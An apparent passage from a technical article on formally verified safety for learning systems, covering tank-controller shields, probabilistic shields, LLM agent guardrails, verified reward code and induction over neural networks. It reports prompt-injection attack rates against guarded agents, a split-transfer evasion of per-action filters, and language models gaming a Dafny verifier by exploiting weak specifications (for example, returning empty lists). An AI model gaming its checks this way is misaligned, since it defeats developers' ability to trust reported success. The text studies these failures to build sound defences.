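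In the tank model, the level can never rise by more than the inflow. If the level was 60, the inflow was 5 and the sensor now reads 68, then something outside the model is adding water, perhaps rain or a second pipe. The model monitor reports the mismatch, and the operator knows that the safety theorem no longer applies. However, the report comes only after the water has risen. At level 95 with an inflow of 5, the same 3 extra units would overflow the tank in the step that exposed the error. The monitor also depends on its measurements. If the sensor always reads too low by the same amount, every measured change in level is still correct, and the monitor detects no error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* addresses this by including sensor uncertainty and actuator disturbance in the monitored model.

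An engineer can make a wrong model less likely by widening it, but the shield then has to guard against conditions that may never occur. Feng and colleagues let the shield start cautious and relax as it learns. In one of their examples, the driver commands an acceleration u and the train actually accelerates at

$$a = \theta u + \varphi$$

where θ and φ are unknown constants, for instance because the brakes are worn. The safety proof uses only bounds on them. With θ at least θ₁ and φ at most φ₁, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₁, and this rate replaces B in the stopping distance. Feng and colleagues prove safety once for all values of the bounds. While the train runs, a second component measures the actual acceleration and tightens the bounds. Better bounds can only raise the guaranteed braking rate, so new knowledge never turns a state that counted as safe into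 an unsafe one. The framework requires this of every invariant.

The measurements are noisy, so the bounds and the final guarantee hold only with high probability. For each rule that updates a bound, the framework generates a formula that the expert must prove to show that the update is statistically sound. In this example, the argument assumes Gaussian noise with a known spread. The theorem still doesn't depend on the driving policy, but it now depends on this assumption about the sensors, which someone has to justify by measuring them.

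### When no shield exists

Some specifications are impossible to enforce. If rain could add 3 units to the tank at any step, no starting level would be safe, because the tank has no drain and would overflow if the rain lasted long enough. The elimination procedure would therefore delete every state.

Such a specification is called unrealizable, and the reason may be hard to spot. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example in which the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be smaller than x. Either rule is easy to follow alone. But if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the second answer must lie strictly between 1 and 2. (If fractions were allowed, the system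 could always answer 1.5.)

One method writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to search for environment moves that defeat every possible response. If the solver finds such moves, no shield exists, and the designer can use them to see why. If it finds none, a longer attack may still exist. When no shield can keep a tank from overflowing in the rain, the designer could add a drain, justify a limit on the rain, or accept a small probability of overflow.

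A shield that limits the risk of each action may not keep the total risk small. Probabilistic shields work on a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. A simple design allows any action that carries at most a 1 per cent risk of failure if the policy acts as safely as possible afterwards. But an untrusted policy may not do so. If it takes a fresh 1 per cent risk a hundred times, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Heck and colleagues show that a widely used type, the δ-shield, gives no safety guarantee because it also judges actions locally. The threshold in TempestPy applies to single actions too, so a threshold of 5 per cent does not limit the risk of a whole run to 5 per cent.

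Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the accumulation by dividing a total risk budget across the steps of an episode. For a budget of 5 per cent and an episode of 100 steps, each step could get 0.05 per cent. If the transition probabilities are known exactly, their shield respects the budget from the first step of training. If the shield estimates them from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. In the version that learns no model, the guarantee applies only to what the learning process converges to.

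A budget keeps the system safe, but it may block policies that were already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no probabilistic shield can both guarantee safety and avoid interfering with safe policies. In their counterexample, a coin toss sends the system into one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and one that certainly leads to disaster, and the specification permits disaster with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room meets the specification, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield observes only the room the system entered, so it can't know what the policy would have done in the other. If it permits the disastrous action in both rooms, it isn't safe, but if it forbids the action in either, it interferes with a safe policy.

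The tank's shield had no such conflict, because whether an action can lead to an overflow doesn't depend on what the policy would do in some other run. For the probabilistic case, Heck and colleagues propose "saturated" shields, which permit a set of policies that can't be enlarged without losing safety. In the example, a saturated shield permits recklessness in only one room. They also give a procedure that uses recorded runs to build safe shields that get progressively closer to saturation, though it can need a very large number of records.

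### Guardrails for language-model agents

Developers now put similar filters around language-model agents, which act by calling tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or send an email. Each call is a structured request with a tool name and arguments, so a program can inspect it before it runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every call against a policy written in Lean. "Policy" here means the operator's rules, not the model that picks the actions. A rule can depend on current data, such as whether the order belongs to this customer, or on past events, such as whether the customer confirmed this exact exchange. If a rule needs data that is missing or malformed, LeanGuard denies the call.

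LeanGuard's main theorem is that whenever the program that evaluates the rules returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy as defined separately in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. The theorem holds for every policy in LeanGuard's rule language and every history of events. Lean checks the proof when it compiles the policy, so no proving happens while the agent runs. If the guard receives accurate data and every consequential call passes through it, the agent cannot carry out a call that the policy forbids, whichever model it uses.

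This is a different kind of theorem from the one about the tank. Applied to the tank, it would show that the code enforces the rule "order 10 only up to level 85", but not that 85 is low enough. Whether the rules prevent harm depends on the people who write them. For one benchmark, Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft rules from a written customer-service policy and corrected them by hand, which gave 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

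Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* that a property of the state holds throughout every run, though the proof is on paper and not in a proof assistant. They treat the language model as a hostile opponent that knows all the rules. Before each action, the SMT solver Z3 checks a formula that combines the current state, a description of the action and the safety rules. If the formula has no solution, the system blocks the action. The proof is ordinary induction over time, although the paper's introduction appeals to Gödel and Turing. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and a permitted one leads to a state that satisfies the rules.

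In Wu and colleagues' main test, an agent may transfer at most 500 units in total and cannot change the limit without a high privilege level. An attacker might split a large payment into three transfers of 200. A filter that checks each transfer separately would approve all three. Their system includes the running total in its state, so the solver rejects the third transfer, which would bring the total to 600. The system made no errors with the five models that produced valid runs. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, not counting the time the model needs to generate the action. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a representative benchmark.

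The first case of the induction holds only if blocking an action is harmless. If it is, every state that satisfies the rules is winning, and the shield only needs to look one step ahead. Blocking a bank transfer is plausibly harmless, because the transfer does not happen. But with the slow valve, water keeps flowing whatever the shield rejects, and blocking an agent halfway through moving a database can also do harm.

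What the solver checks also limits the guarantee. Wu and colleagues' system permits an action if the formula has a solution, meaning the action is compatible with the rules. In their model each action has exactly one result, so a compatible action is also safe. When the environment is uncertain, a compatible action can be unsafe. For example, if a tank is at level 98 and must stay at or below 100, an inflow of 5 is compatible with the rule because users might draw 3 units, but the tank overflows if they draw nothing. A sound check would have the solver search for an outcome that breaks the rules, and permit the action only if none exists.

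### What a tool call really does

Both guardrails check a description of the action, so the guarantee covers the real action only if the description is accurate. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume this under the name "Structured Intent Fidelity", which means that the executed action does what its formal counterpart says and has no side effects outside the model. For each tool in LeanGuard's second benchmark, a hand-reviewed contract lists the data that a call reads or changes. If a tool described as saving a draft also publishes it, the guard approves a publication it never checked, even though all the theorems still hold.

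The assumption is easiest to defend for narrow tools. A refund function has a few arguments and one main effect, while a shell command can do almost anything the computer can. LeanGuard blocks calls whose effects its contracts cannot determine. It blocked 5,792 such calls in that benchmark, nearly half of them general shell commands. This preserves the guarantee but limits the agent's use of its most versatile tools.

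Some harm involves no tool call. In 289 attack episodes that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the guard allowed no call that changed anything. The damage was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

### The cost to the task

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. DTap tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent, either directly in the request or indirectly in data that the agent reads. These are the success rates in per cent, with LeanGuard explaining each denial to the agent:

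| | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tasks | 72.7 | 70.9 |
| DTap, direct attacks | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| DTap, indirect attacks | 22.3 | 3.8 |
| DTap, legitimate tasks | 53.1 | 12.5 |

On τ²-bench, the unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With LeanGuard they carried out none, as the theorem guarantees. The overall drop in task success is not statistically significant, but LeanGuard seems likely to reduce success slightly. Success on the shop tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points, and in a repeated run with one of the models, success over all tasks fell from 86.5 to 82.2 per cent.

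Success on legitimate DTap tasks fell far more, mainly because of the rules Sankar and colleagues chose. The rules let agents read data but not change it, so an agent could not book a trip or place a trade even when the user wanted it to. In the telephone domain, where legitimate tasks rarely need changes, success stayed at 75 per cent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. In domains where tasks depend on changes, the low attack rates are weak evidence of how well a guard would protect an agent that is allowed to make them.

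Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded agents, by contrast, performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. Those agents could adapt to the shield because it was applied during learning, whereas the Qwen models were trained without LeanGuard. Explaining why a call was denied partly compensates for this lack of training with the shield. When calls were refused without explanation, the 2-billion-parameter model often repeated them, making 271 blocked attempts at 141 distinct actions, compared with 144 attempts at 104 actions when it received explanations.

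Lean can also search for a permitted alternative to a denied call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 denials caused by a wrong argument. For 88 of them, Lean found a small change to the call and proved that the policy allows it, typically within 2 milliseconds. In most of these cases, the agent had tried to refund a purchase to the wrong payment method, and the repair changed it to the original one. The search ran only after the episodes had ended, so nobody has yet measured how many more tasks the agents would complete with it.

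## What can be proved about reward code, and what does the proof leave out?

A shield blocks certain actions, but the reward determines which policy training produces. A proof can show that reward code computes the reward its specification describes. It can also show that maximising this reward has the consequence its designers expect, for example that an added bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. It can't show that the trained system does what the designers wanted, because a proof can only cover what somebody has written down as a formula.

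### Rewards with memory

A reward often depends on what happened earlier. A robot that reaches an office should earn something only if it has already picked up the coffee. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write such rewards as finite state machines. A reward machine has finitely many states, a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the latest events, and a rule that sets the reward. A separate labelling function reports which events occurred at each step. Their running example pays a robot for delivering coffee without stepping on any decorations:

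```
waiting:    coffee → carrying, reward 0     decoration → end, reward 0
carrying:   office → end, reward 1          decoration → end, reward 0
```

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged. The specification is that the robot earns 1 if it picks up coffee and later reaches the office without breaking a decoration before then, and 0 otherwise. Since a history of events is a list, structural induction can prove that the machine meets this specification. The proof shows that while the machine is running, no decoration has broken and the machine is in the state "carrying" if and only if the robot has picked up coffee. This holds for the empty list. When one more event is added to a list, the table gives a short case to check for each possible event.

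The machine's finite memory limits what it can express. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, it cannot count how many times the robot has visited a place, because the count has no upper limit. The proof also takes the labels as given, without checking them against the office. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a definition in which the machine changes state according to the observed labels. The theorem therefore still holds if a camera mistakes an empty cup for coffee and the machine gives a reward for a delivery that never happened.

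### A loss function with a proof

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers a number called the loss. A loss is a reward with the sign reversed. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, turn a temporal-logic formula into a loss and prove in Isabelle that the translation is correct. Their formulas describe finite traces, which are lists of states such as the tank's level at each step. The formulas form an inductive datatype, so the loss can be a recursive function with one case per constructor. In simplified form, the main cases are:

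```
loss(a ≤ b, t)          = max(a − b, 0), with a and b read at step t
loss(p and q, t)        = max(loss(p, t), loss(q, t))
loss(p or q, t)         = min(loss(p, t), loss(q, t))
loss(always p, t)       = max(loss(p, t), loss(always p, t + 1))
loss(eventually p, t)   = min(loss(p, t), loss(eventually p, t + 1))
```

"Always" contributes 0 past the end of the trace, and "eventually" contributes 1. If the tank's levels are 85, 95, 103 and 98, the formula "always x ≤ 100" has a loss of max(0, 0, 3, 0) = 3, the size of the worst overflow.

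The soundness theorem is that the loss is never negative and equals zero exactly when the formula is true of the trace. The proof is by induction on the formula and on the number of steps left in the trace. For example, the loss for "p and q" is the larger of the losses for p and q. Since neither loss is negative, the larger is zero exactly when both are zero, which by the induction hypotheses means that p and q are both true. The other cases are similar.

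The loss function has no case for negation. Every true formula has a loss of zero, whether it holds narrowly or by a wide margin, so the loss of "not p" cannot be calculated from the loss of p alone. Chevallier and colleagues wrote a function that rewrites a negated formula into an equivalent one without negation, and proved the equivalence.

Gradient descent also needs derivatives, and max has a kink where its two arguments are equal. The real loss function therefore replaces max(a, b) with

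$$\tau \ln\left(e^{a/\tau} + e^{b/\tau}\right)$$

and min with a similar expression. The smaller the smoothing parameter τ, the closer these come to the originals. For the smoothed loss, the theorem is that it tends to zero as τ does exactly when the formula is true. Another theorem establishes that a second recursive function computes the derivative correctly. Isabelle then translates both functions into OCaml code, which the machine-learning library PyTorch calls during training.

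An earlier version of this work, *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), claims "enhanced guarantees about the correctness of the whole pipeline". The theorems cover only the loss and its derivative over the real numbers, while PyTorch, the translation to OCaml and the computer's arithmetic remain in the trusted base. The arithmetic can matter. With τ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, an overflow of 4 units in the tank would make the formula above compute e⁸⁰⁰, too large for a standard 64-bit number. Chevallier and colleagues replace the formula with an equivalent one that fails in fewer cases. As printed, though, the replacement factors out the smaller of a and b, so it would still compute e⁸⁰⁰ here. Factoring out the larger would avoid the problem. All these versions are equal over the real numbers, so a proof of equality doesn't show which ones avoid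 the problem.

A sound loss can also be useless for learning. Suppose the formula is "eventually x ≥ 80" and the level stays between 20 and 30. The loss is the minimum of the shortfalls at each step and a constant 1 from the end of the trace. Every shortfall is at least 50, so the loss is 1, which correctly indicates that the formula is false. But raising the level slightly doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't improve the controller. Measuring the level as a fraction of the tank's capacity fixes this, because the shortfalls are then less than 1.

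In the main experiments, a network learned to imitate a demonstrated path of 100 points and was then trained again with the logical loss added. There were five tasks, including avoiding a disk, visiting two places, and making a loop. The paths changed as intended, but the imitation error rose from 0.0587 to between 0.0681 and 0.0807. The logical loss never reached zero. It ended at 0.0263 for the disk task, and Chevallier and colleagues attribute such remaining losses mainly to the smoothing. This is plausible, since even if all 100 points stayed well clear of the disk, the smoothed loss would be about 0.005 × ln 101, or 0.023. They also acknowledge that some paths may violate their formulas slightly, because the imitation and the constraint conflict. Proving the loss correct therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained path satisfies the formula. Checking that requires evaluating the formula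 on the finished path without smoothing.

The same group extended the method to signal temporal logic, which can express time limits such as "within 5 to 10 seconds" and allows irregular measurements. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) formalises a version in which true formulas score positive and false ones score negative, so negation only flips the sign. The group again proved soundness and the correctness of the derivative. In their case study, the optimiser adjusted a medical robot's path through a room until the robot fetched medicine, delivered it to a bed and returned to its dock within 50 seconds, without hitting the furniture.

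### Bonuses that cancel

If the coffee robot gets no reward until it delivers the coffee, it may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress, a technique called reward shaping. But these bonuses can change which policy is best.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times its value, for some γ below 1. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of bonus that never changes the optimal policies, a result that Toro Icarte and colleagues restate. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a run of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

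$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\bigr) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The proof is by induction on the length of the run. With no steps, both sides are zero. Suppose the left side equals γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. The next step adds γⁿ⁺¹Φ(sₙ₊₁) − γⁿΦ(sₙ), and the γⁿΦ(sₙ) terms cancel, which leaves γⁿ⁺¹Φ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(s₀).

For example, if γ = 0.9 and a run passes through states with potentials 0, 10 and 20, the first bonus is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 and the second is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. Their discounted sum is 9 + 0.9 × 8 = 16.2, which equals 0.81 × 20.

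If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. When runs can end, the designer has to give every final state a potential of zero. Otherwise a run that stopped after the two steps above would keep its 16.2, and a policy might head for that state just to collect it.

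Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically from a reward machine. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, their method gives −0.9 for "waiting", −1 for "carrying" and 0 for the end. The discounted bonuses then total 0.9 whether the robot breaks a decoration straight away, fetches and delivers the coffee, or waits forever and collects 0.09 at every step, so only the machine's own reward of 1 for delivery distinguishes the three.

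Suppose the tank's reward adds 9 whenever the level rises from below 80 to 80 or more, and subtracts nothing when it falls. If users draw enough water, a controller can collect the 9 every second step by letting the level drop and refilling the tank. The discounted total is 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47, so repeating this forever yields more than finishing a task worth 40. With a potential of 10 at levels of 80 or more and 0 below, each rise still adds 9. The next fall subtracts 10, which is equivalent to 9 after one step of discounting, so the loop yields nothing.

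### Convergence to the best policy

The shaping theorem concerns which policies are optimal, and a learning algorithm may never find one. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, used Rocq to prove that two classic algorithms do. One of them, value iteration, keeps an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward obtainable from each state s. It starts with zero everywhere and repeatedly applies

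$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_n(s')\bigr)$$

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward.

If two estimates differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one round. A round leaves the true values unchanged (they are a fixed point), so by induction the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, an error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 rounds.

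The estimates may never reach the true values exactly, however many rounds are run, so the proof also needs a way to reason about the limit. Vajjha and colleagues use a rule called metric coinduction. If a closed property holds for the first estimate and every round preserves it, then by this rule it also holds in the limit. The property "at most 100" is closed, but "less than 100" is not, because every term of the sequence 90, 99, 99.9, ... is below 100 and its limit is 100.

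The other algorithm, policy iteration, repeatedly replaces a policy with one that is at least as good. It eventually stops because there are only finitely many policies. Vajjha and colleagues prove that it reaches an optimal policy too. Chevallier's thesis, *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning* (2024), also formalises both algorithms, using Isabelle. It adds Dvoretzky's theorem on random approximation, which is needed to prove convergence for Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from experience without knowing T.

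The CertRL theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and known probabilities and rewards. Modern systems mostly use neural networks to estimate values, which can remove the guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that Q-learning with a table of values converges to an optimal policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, but that DQN, its best-known neural version, has no such guarantee.

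CertRL's theorems also hold whether or not the reward is a good one, because R can be any function from transitions to numbers. Vajjha and colleagues apply the theorems to a small grid in which a turtle earns 1 for each star and loses 10 for each red square. If a programmer swapped the two rewards by mistake, the proof would still hold, and value iteration would converge to a policy that seeks out red squares.

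### Satisfying the formula without doing the task

The Edinburgh group saw this gap between formula and intention in one of its simpler demonstrations. An optimiser adjusted a path of 50 points from one corner of a square to the other, and the formula required every point to stay at least 0.1 from the centre of a forbidden disk. Without a speed limit, the optimiser placed two consecutive points far enough apart that the path crossed the disk between them. No point was inside the disk, so the loss for the avoidance constraint was zero, as the soundness theorem requires.

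Chevallier and colleagues added limits on speed and acceleration, and the path then curved around the disk. But their speed limit allows steps of up to 0.15, and a straight step of that length can still cut 0.034 into the disk with both ends outside it. Requiring each point to stay at least 0.125 from the centre would prevent this for straight steps. A proof assistant could check that calculation, but somebody would first have to notice that the space between the points matters.

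The problem grows when a learning system searches for ways to satisfy the specification. Proof checkers and program verifiers are attractive graders because they reject any attempt that contains an error, however convincing it looks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source language models to write programs in Dafny, a language that includes specifications in the code and uses automated solvers to check the program against them. The reward depended on whether the program compiled and passed verification. On programming problems from the APPS dataset, the verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent.

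Tan then found that the models had been exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs, which Tan calls specification hacking. For example, a model trained on Burstall's sorting specification could satisfy it by returning the empty list every time, so training would not push it to learn to sort. The verifier worked correctly, because the programs did meet their specifications.

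After filtering out tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications, Tan trained models that could also revise their programs in response to the verifier's messages. Their pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, which suggests that models can still learn from a verifier once the easiest loopholes are gone. The result was lower than the first run's, but the tasks and training set-up were also different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original gain was spurious.

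A model asked to prove a given theorem cannot choose an easier statement, and a proof that passes the check is what the designers asked for. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean to grade both whole proofs and individual tactics. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one score and the rest get another. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, this raised STP-Lean's success rate from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent with 64 attempts per problem. It made no difference on a second benchmark, ProofNet, with the same number of attempts.

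Kim and Yun interpret their scores as approximate potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that the proof so far can still be completed. But a valid tactic that makes no progress receives the same score as one that does, even though its difference in potential would be much smaller. The bonuses therefore don't cancel exactly, so the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policies doesn't apply. Training against a checker also rewards any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a kernel bug like those found in Lean in 2026.

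### Learned rewards

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Developers then often train a second neural network, a reward model, to predict how people would judge an output, and use its predictions as the reward. Someone could prove that the code evaluates this network correctly, but that would show only that the score is the one the weights produce. Proving that the score is right would require a specification of what people would judge to be good, and the developers trained a network because they had no such specification. Even for the narrower job of scoring single steps of an argument, Kim and Yun see little clarity about how to define the reward, which is one reason they turned to Lean.

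The shaping theorem and the convergence proofs still apply, because neither depends on where the reward came from. If the reward model gives high scores to confident nonsense, an optimal policy for that reward will produce confident nonsense wherever it scores best. Proving that the reward model never gives such output a high score would require a precise definition of confident nonsense and a proof about the trained weights.

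## Does a neural network really have no structure to induct over?

Any proof about a reward model's trained weights faces an objection that some people who verify software raise against all proofs about neural networks. Its premises are:

1. Proofs about programs need a recursive datatype to induct over.
2. A neural network's computation has no such datatype.
3. So these proofs do not apply to neural networks.

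Premise 1 is true of structural induction by definition, but not of proofs about programs in general. An SMT solver can verify a single tank controller at every real-valued level without induction, and the check on the radiotherapy software worked in much the same way. Even if premise 2 were true, the argument would rule out only proofs by structural induction.

Premise 2 is false as stated, because a network is a list of layers and induction works on lists. The truth behind it is that a single trained network has a fixed number of layers, so someone could replace an induction over ten layers with ten written-out steps. But the same is true of a single tank controller, whose tree has a fixed depth. In both cases, induction is necessary only when the theorem covers every depth.

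### A theorem about networks of every size

Networks can be an inductive datatype with two constructors. Out(W, b) is a final layer, and Hidden(W, b, n) puts a hidden layer in front of the network n:

```
run(Out(W, b), x)         = Wx + b
run(Hidden(W, b, n), x)   = run(n, ReLU(Wx + b))
```

Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *CheckINN*, built a library of this kind for the prover Imandra. They distinguish structural properties from reachability properties. A structural property is a claim about every network that meets some condition on its layers or weights. A reachability property is a claim that one given network maps every input in a given set to an output in another given set. According to a companion paper, *Neural Networks in Imandra* (2022), structural properties require induction on the network, while simplification and arithmetic can settle reachability properties.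 There is similar work in Isabelle and, more recently, in Lean, where *TorchLean* (2026) gives networks a precise meaning as computation graphs.

Their main structural example is monotonicity. For two vectors, x ≤ y means that each entry of x is at most the corresponding entry of y. If no weight of a network n is negative and x ≤ y, then run(n, x) ≤ run(n, y). We prove this by structural induction on n.

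*Case Out(W, b).* The two outputs differ by W(y − x). No entry of W or of y − x is negative, so no entry of their product is negative either.

*Case Hidden(W, b, n).* By the same calculation, Wx + b ≤ Wy + b. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the two vectors that n receives are in order. The induction hypothesis applies to every ordered pair of inputs to n, so the outputs are in order too.

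The proof works for any activation function that never decreases, and for networks of any depth and width. Desmartin and colleagues needed to supply only two lemmas for Imandra to complete the induction by itself. Their version also assumes positive biases and inputs, which the proof above doesn't need because the biases cancel and only the difference between the inputs matters.

To use the theorem for the tank, we give the network the free space s = 100 − x instead of the level x. If no weight is negative, the network never orders less water when there is more room. Its largest order then comes when the tank is empty (s = 100), so running the network once on that input gives an upper limit on its output at every level.

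However, the condition on the weights excludes many useful networks. The two-unit network from the first section never orders less when more space is free, yet no ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute it. Another induction over layers shows that the slope of such a network with a single input never decreases as the input grows, but this controller's slope drops from 0.5 to 0 at s = 20. Ordinary training also produces weights of both signs. Desmartin and colleagues concede that useful structural properties are hard to find.

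### How far an output can move

A second theorem places no condition on the weights. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For every network f with L layers and all inputs x and y,

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le \|W_L\| \cdots \|W_1\| \cdot \|x - y\|$$

The proof is again by induction over layers. Multiplying by W scales the distance between two vectors by at most ‖W‖, adding b to both leaves the distance unchanged, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that could replace the product of norms, and it measures how sensitive the output is to the input.

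This bound can prove that a tank controller is safe. If f(100) = 0 and the product of the norms is at most 1, then at any level x below 100 the controller orders at most 100 − x, so the tank can't overflow. The two-unit network meets both conditions because it orders nothing at level 100 and its two matrices have norms √2 and √0.5, whose product is 1.

The network's true Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so the bound is twice as large as necessary. The second matrix has its greatest effect when the two hidden units move in opposite directions, but raising the level never moves them that way. The product assumes the worst case for each layer separately, even if these cases can't occur together. The excess can grow with depth. Ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, however insensitive the network is.

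Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the bound is. For a small classifier with two inputs, the product was 389, while the steepest slope among a million sampled points was 144. For ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier, the product exceeded the steepest sampled slope by about 40 orders of magnitude. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the true constant lies between the two figures. When they tried harder inputs on the smaller ResNet18, the slopes less than doubled, which suggests the true constant is much closer to the sampled figure.

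Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the product ignores the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. Methods that use this fact give tighter bounds, but they usually solve one large optimisation problem covering all the layers, which takes a lot of computation for big networks. Syed and Hu offer formulas that need less computation and recover part of the improvement. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the large problem into a sequence of small ones and consider only inputs near a chosen point, where many units have a narrower range of slopes.

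Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is much harder. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that it is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient recursion over the layers can return the exact value unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a stronger conjecture, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. Induction over layers gives a valid bound for every network, but a tight bound generally requires analyzing the particular network's weights.

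### Correct gradients for every graph

Structural proofs also apply to the code that trains networks. Errors in this code are hard to notice because noisy data or a poor choice of model can also stall training. To avoid such errors, Selsam, Liang and Dill wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved its central algorithm correct (*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, 2017).

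Certigrad works on computation graphs, in which each node is an operation. Some nodes draw random numbers, so Certigrad estimates the gradient from samples. The theorem is that for every graph that meets certain preconditions, the expected value of the estimate equals the gradient of the expected loss. Chevallier and colleagues proved a derivative correct for losses built from temporal logic, whereas this theorem covers any graph that a user assembles from Certigrad's operations, provided it meets the preconditions.

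Selsam and colleagues used the proof to guide the programming. They began with a placeholder that always returned zero, and whenever the proof seemed to need induction on a data structure, they made the program recurse on that structure. Working on the proof also revealed missing preconditions, such as the requirement that every node have a unique identifier. They then wrote a faster version and proved it equivalent to the first, which exposed two more programming errors. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Certigrad trained a model as well as TensorFlow did and took only 7 per cent longer per pass through the data.

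The theorem is about real numbers, while the running program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library for matrix operations. The theorem also does not cover the network that training produces. Correct gradients can lead to a safe controller or an unsafe one, depending on the loss, the data and the starting weights.

### Same structure, different weights

Here are two controllers for the tank:

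$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - 0.1x) \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - 0.09x)$$

The controllers f and g are each a single ReLU unit with one weight and one bias. At level 100, f orders nothing and the tank stays at 100. At the same level, g orders 1, and the tank reaches 101 if nobody draws water.

A theorem that depends only on the number of layers, their widths and the activation function applies to both controllers or to neither, so it can't prove that f is safe. The monotonicity theorem doesn't distinguish them either, because both have non-negative weights and biases when written in terms of the free space s, as ReLU(0.1s) and ReLU(0.09s + 1). The sensitivity argument does distinguish them, but only because it uses the order at level 100, which someone has to calculate from the weights.

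The same is true of the trees with thresholds 90 and 98, which is why we proved a checker correct once and then ran it on each tree. The same approach works for networks. Bound propagation computes guaranteed ranges for a network's values layer by layer, and a single induction over layers proves that these ranges are correct. The difference between trees and networks must therefore be how much such a check can establish about a particular network.

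Desmartin and colleagues found that recursive structure could even hinder verification. With matrices stored as lists, Imandra had to unfold several layers of recursion to read a single weight. For the ACAS Xu networks, which approximate a collision-avoidance table, they replaced the lists with functions from positions to weights, which removed most of the recursion. They also pruned the networks to a tenth of their original size. Imandra then settled about half of the cases they tried within five minutes each, but it still could not handle the full networks.

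### Layers without specifications

When people write a program, they usually know what each part is for, and this knowledge supplies the induction hypotheses. In Burstall's compiler, the code for each subexpression leaves that subexpression's value on top of the stack. In the tank's checker, the hypothesis about each branch was the same as the claim about the whole tree, but with a possibly lower limit on the level.

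A network's layers do a different job from the network as a whole. To prevent overflow, the two-unit network must satisfy f(x) ≤ 100 − x. Its output layer never receives the level x, only the hidden values h₁ = ReLU(x − 80) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 100), so we can't simply assume the same claim about it. We need a statement that connects the hidden values to the level. One that works is that h₁ ≥ x − 80 and h₂ = 0 at every level up to 100. The next level is then at most

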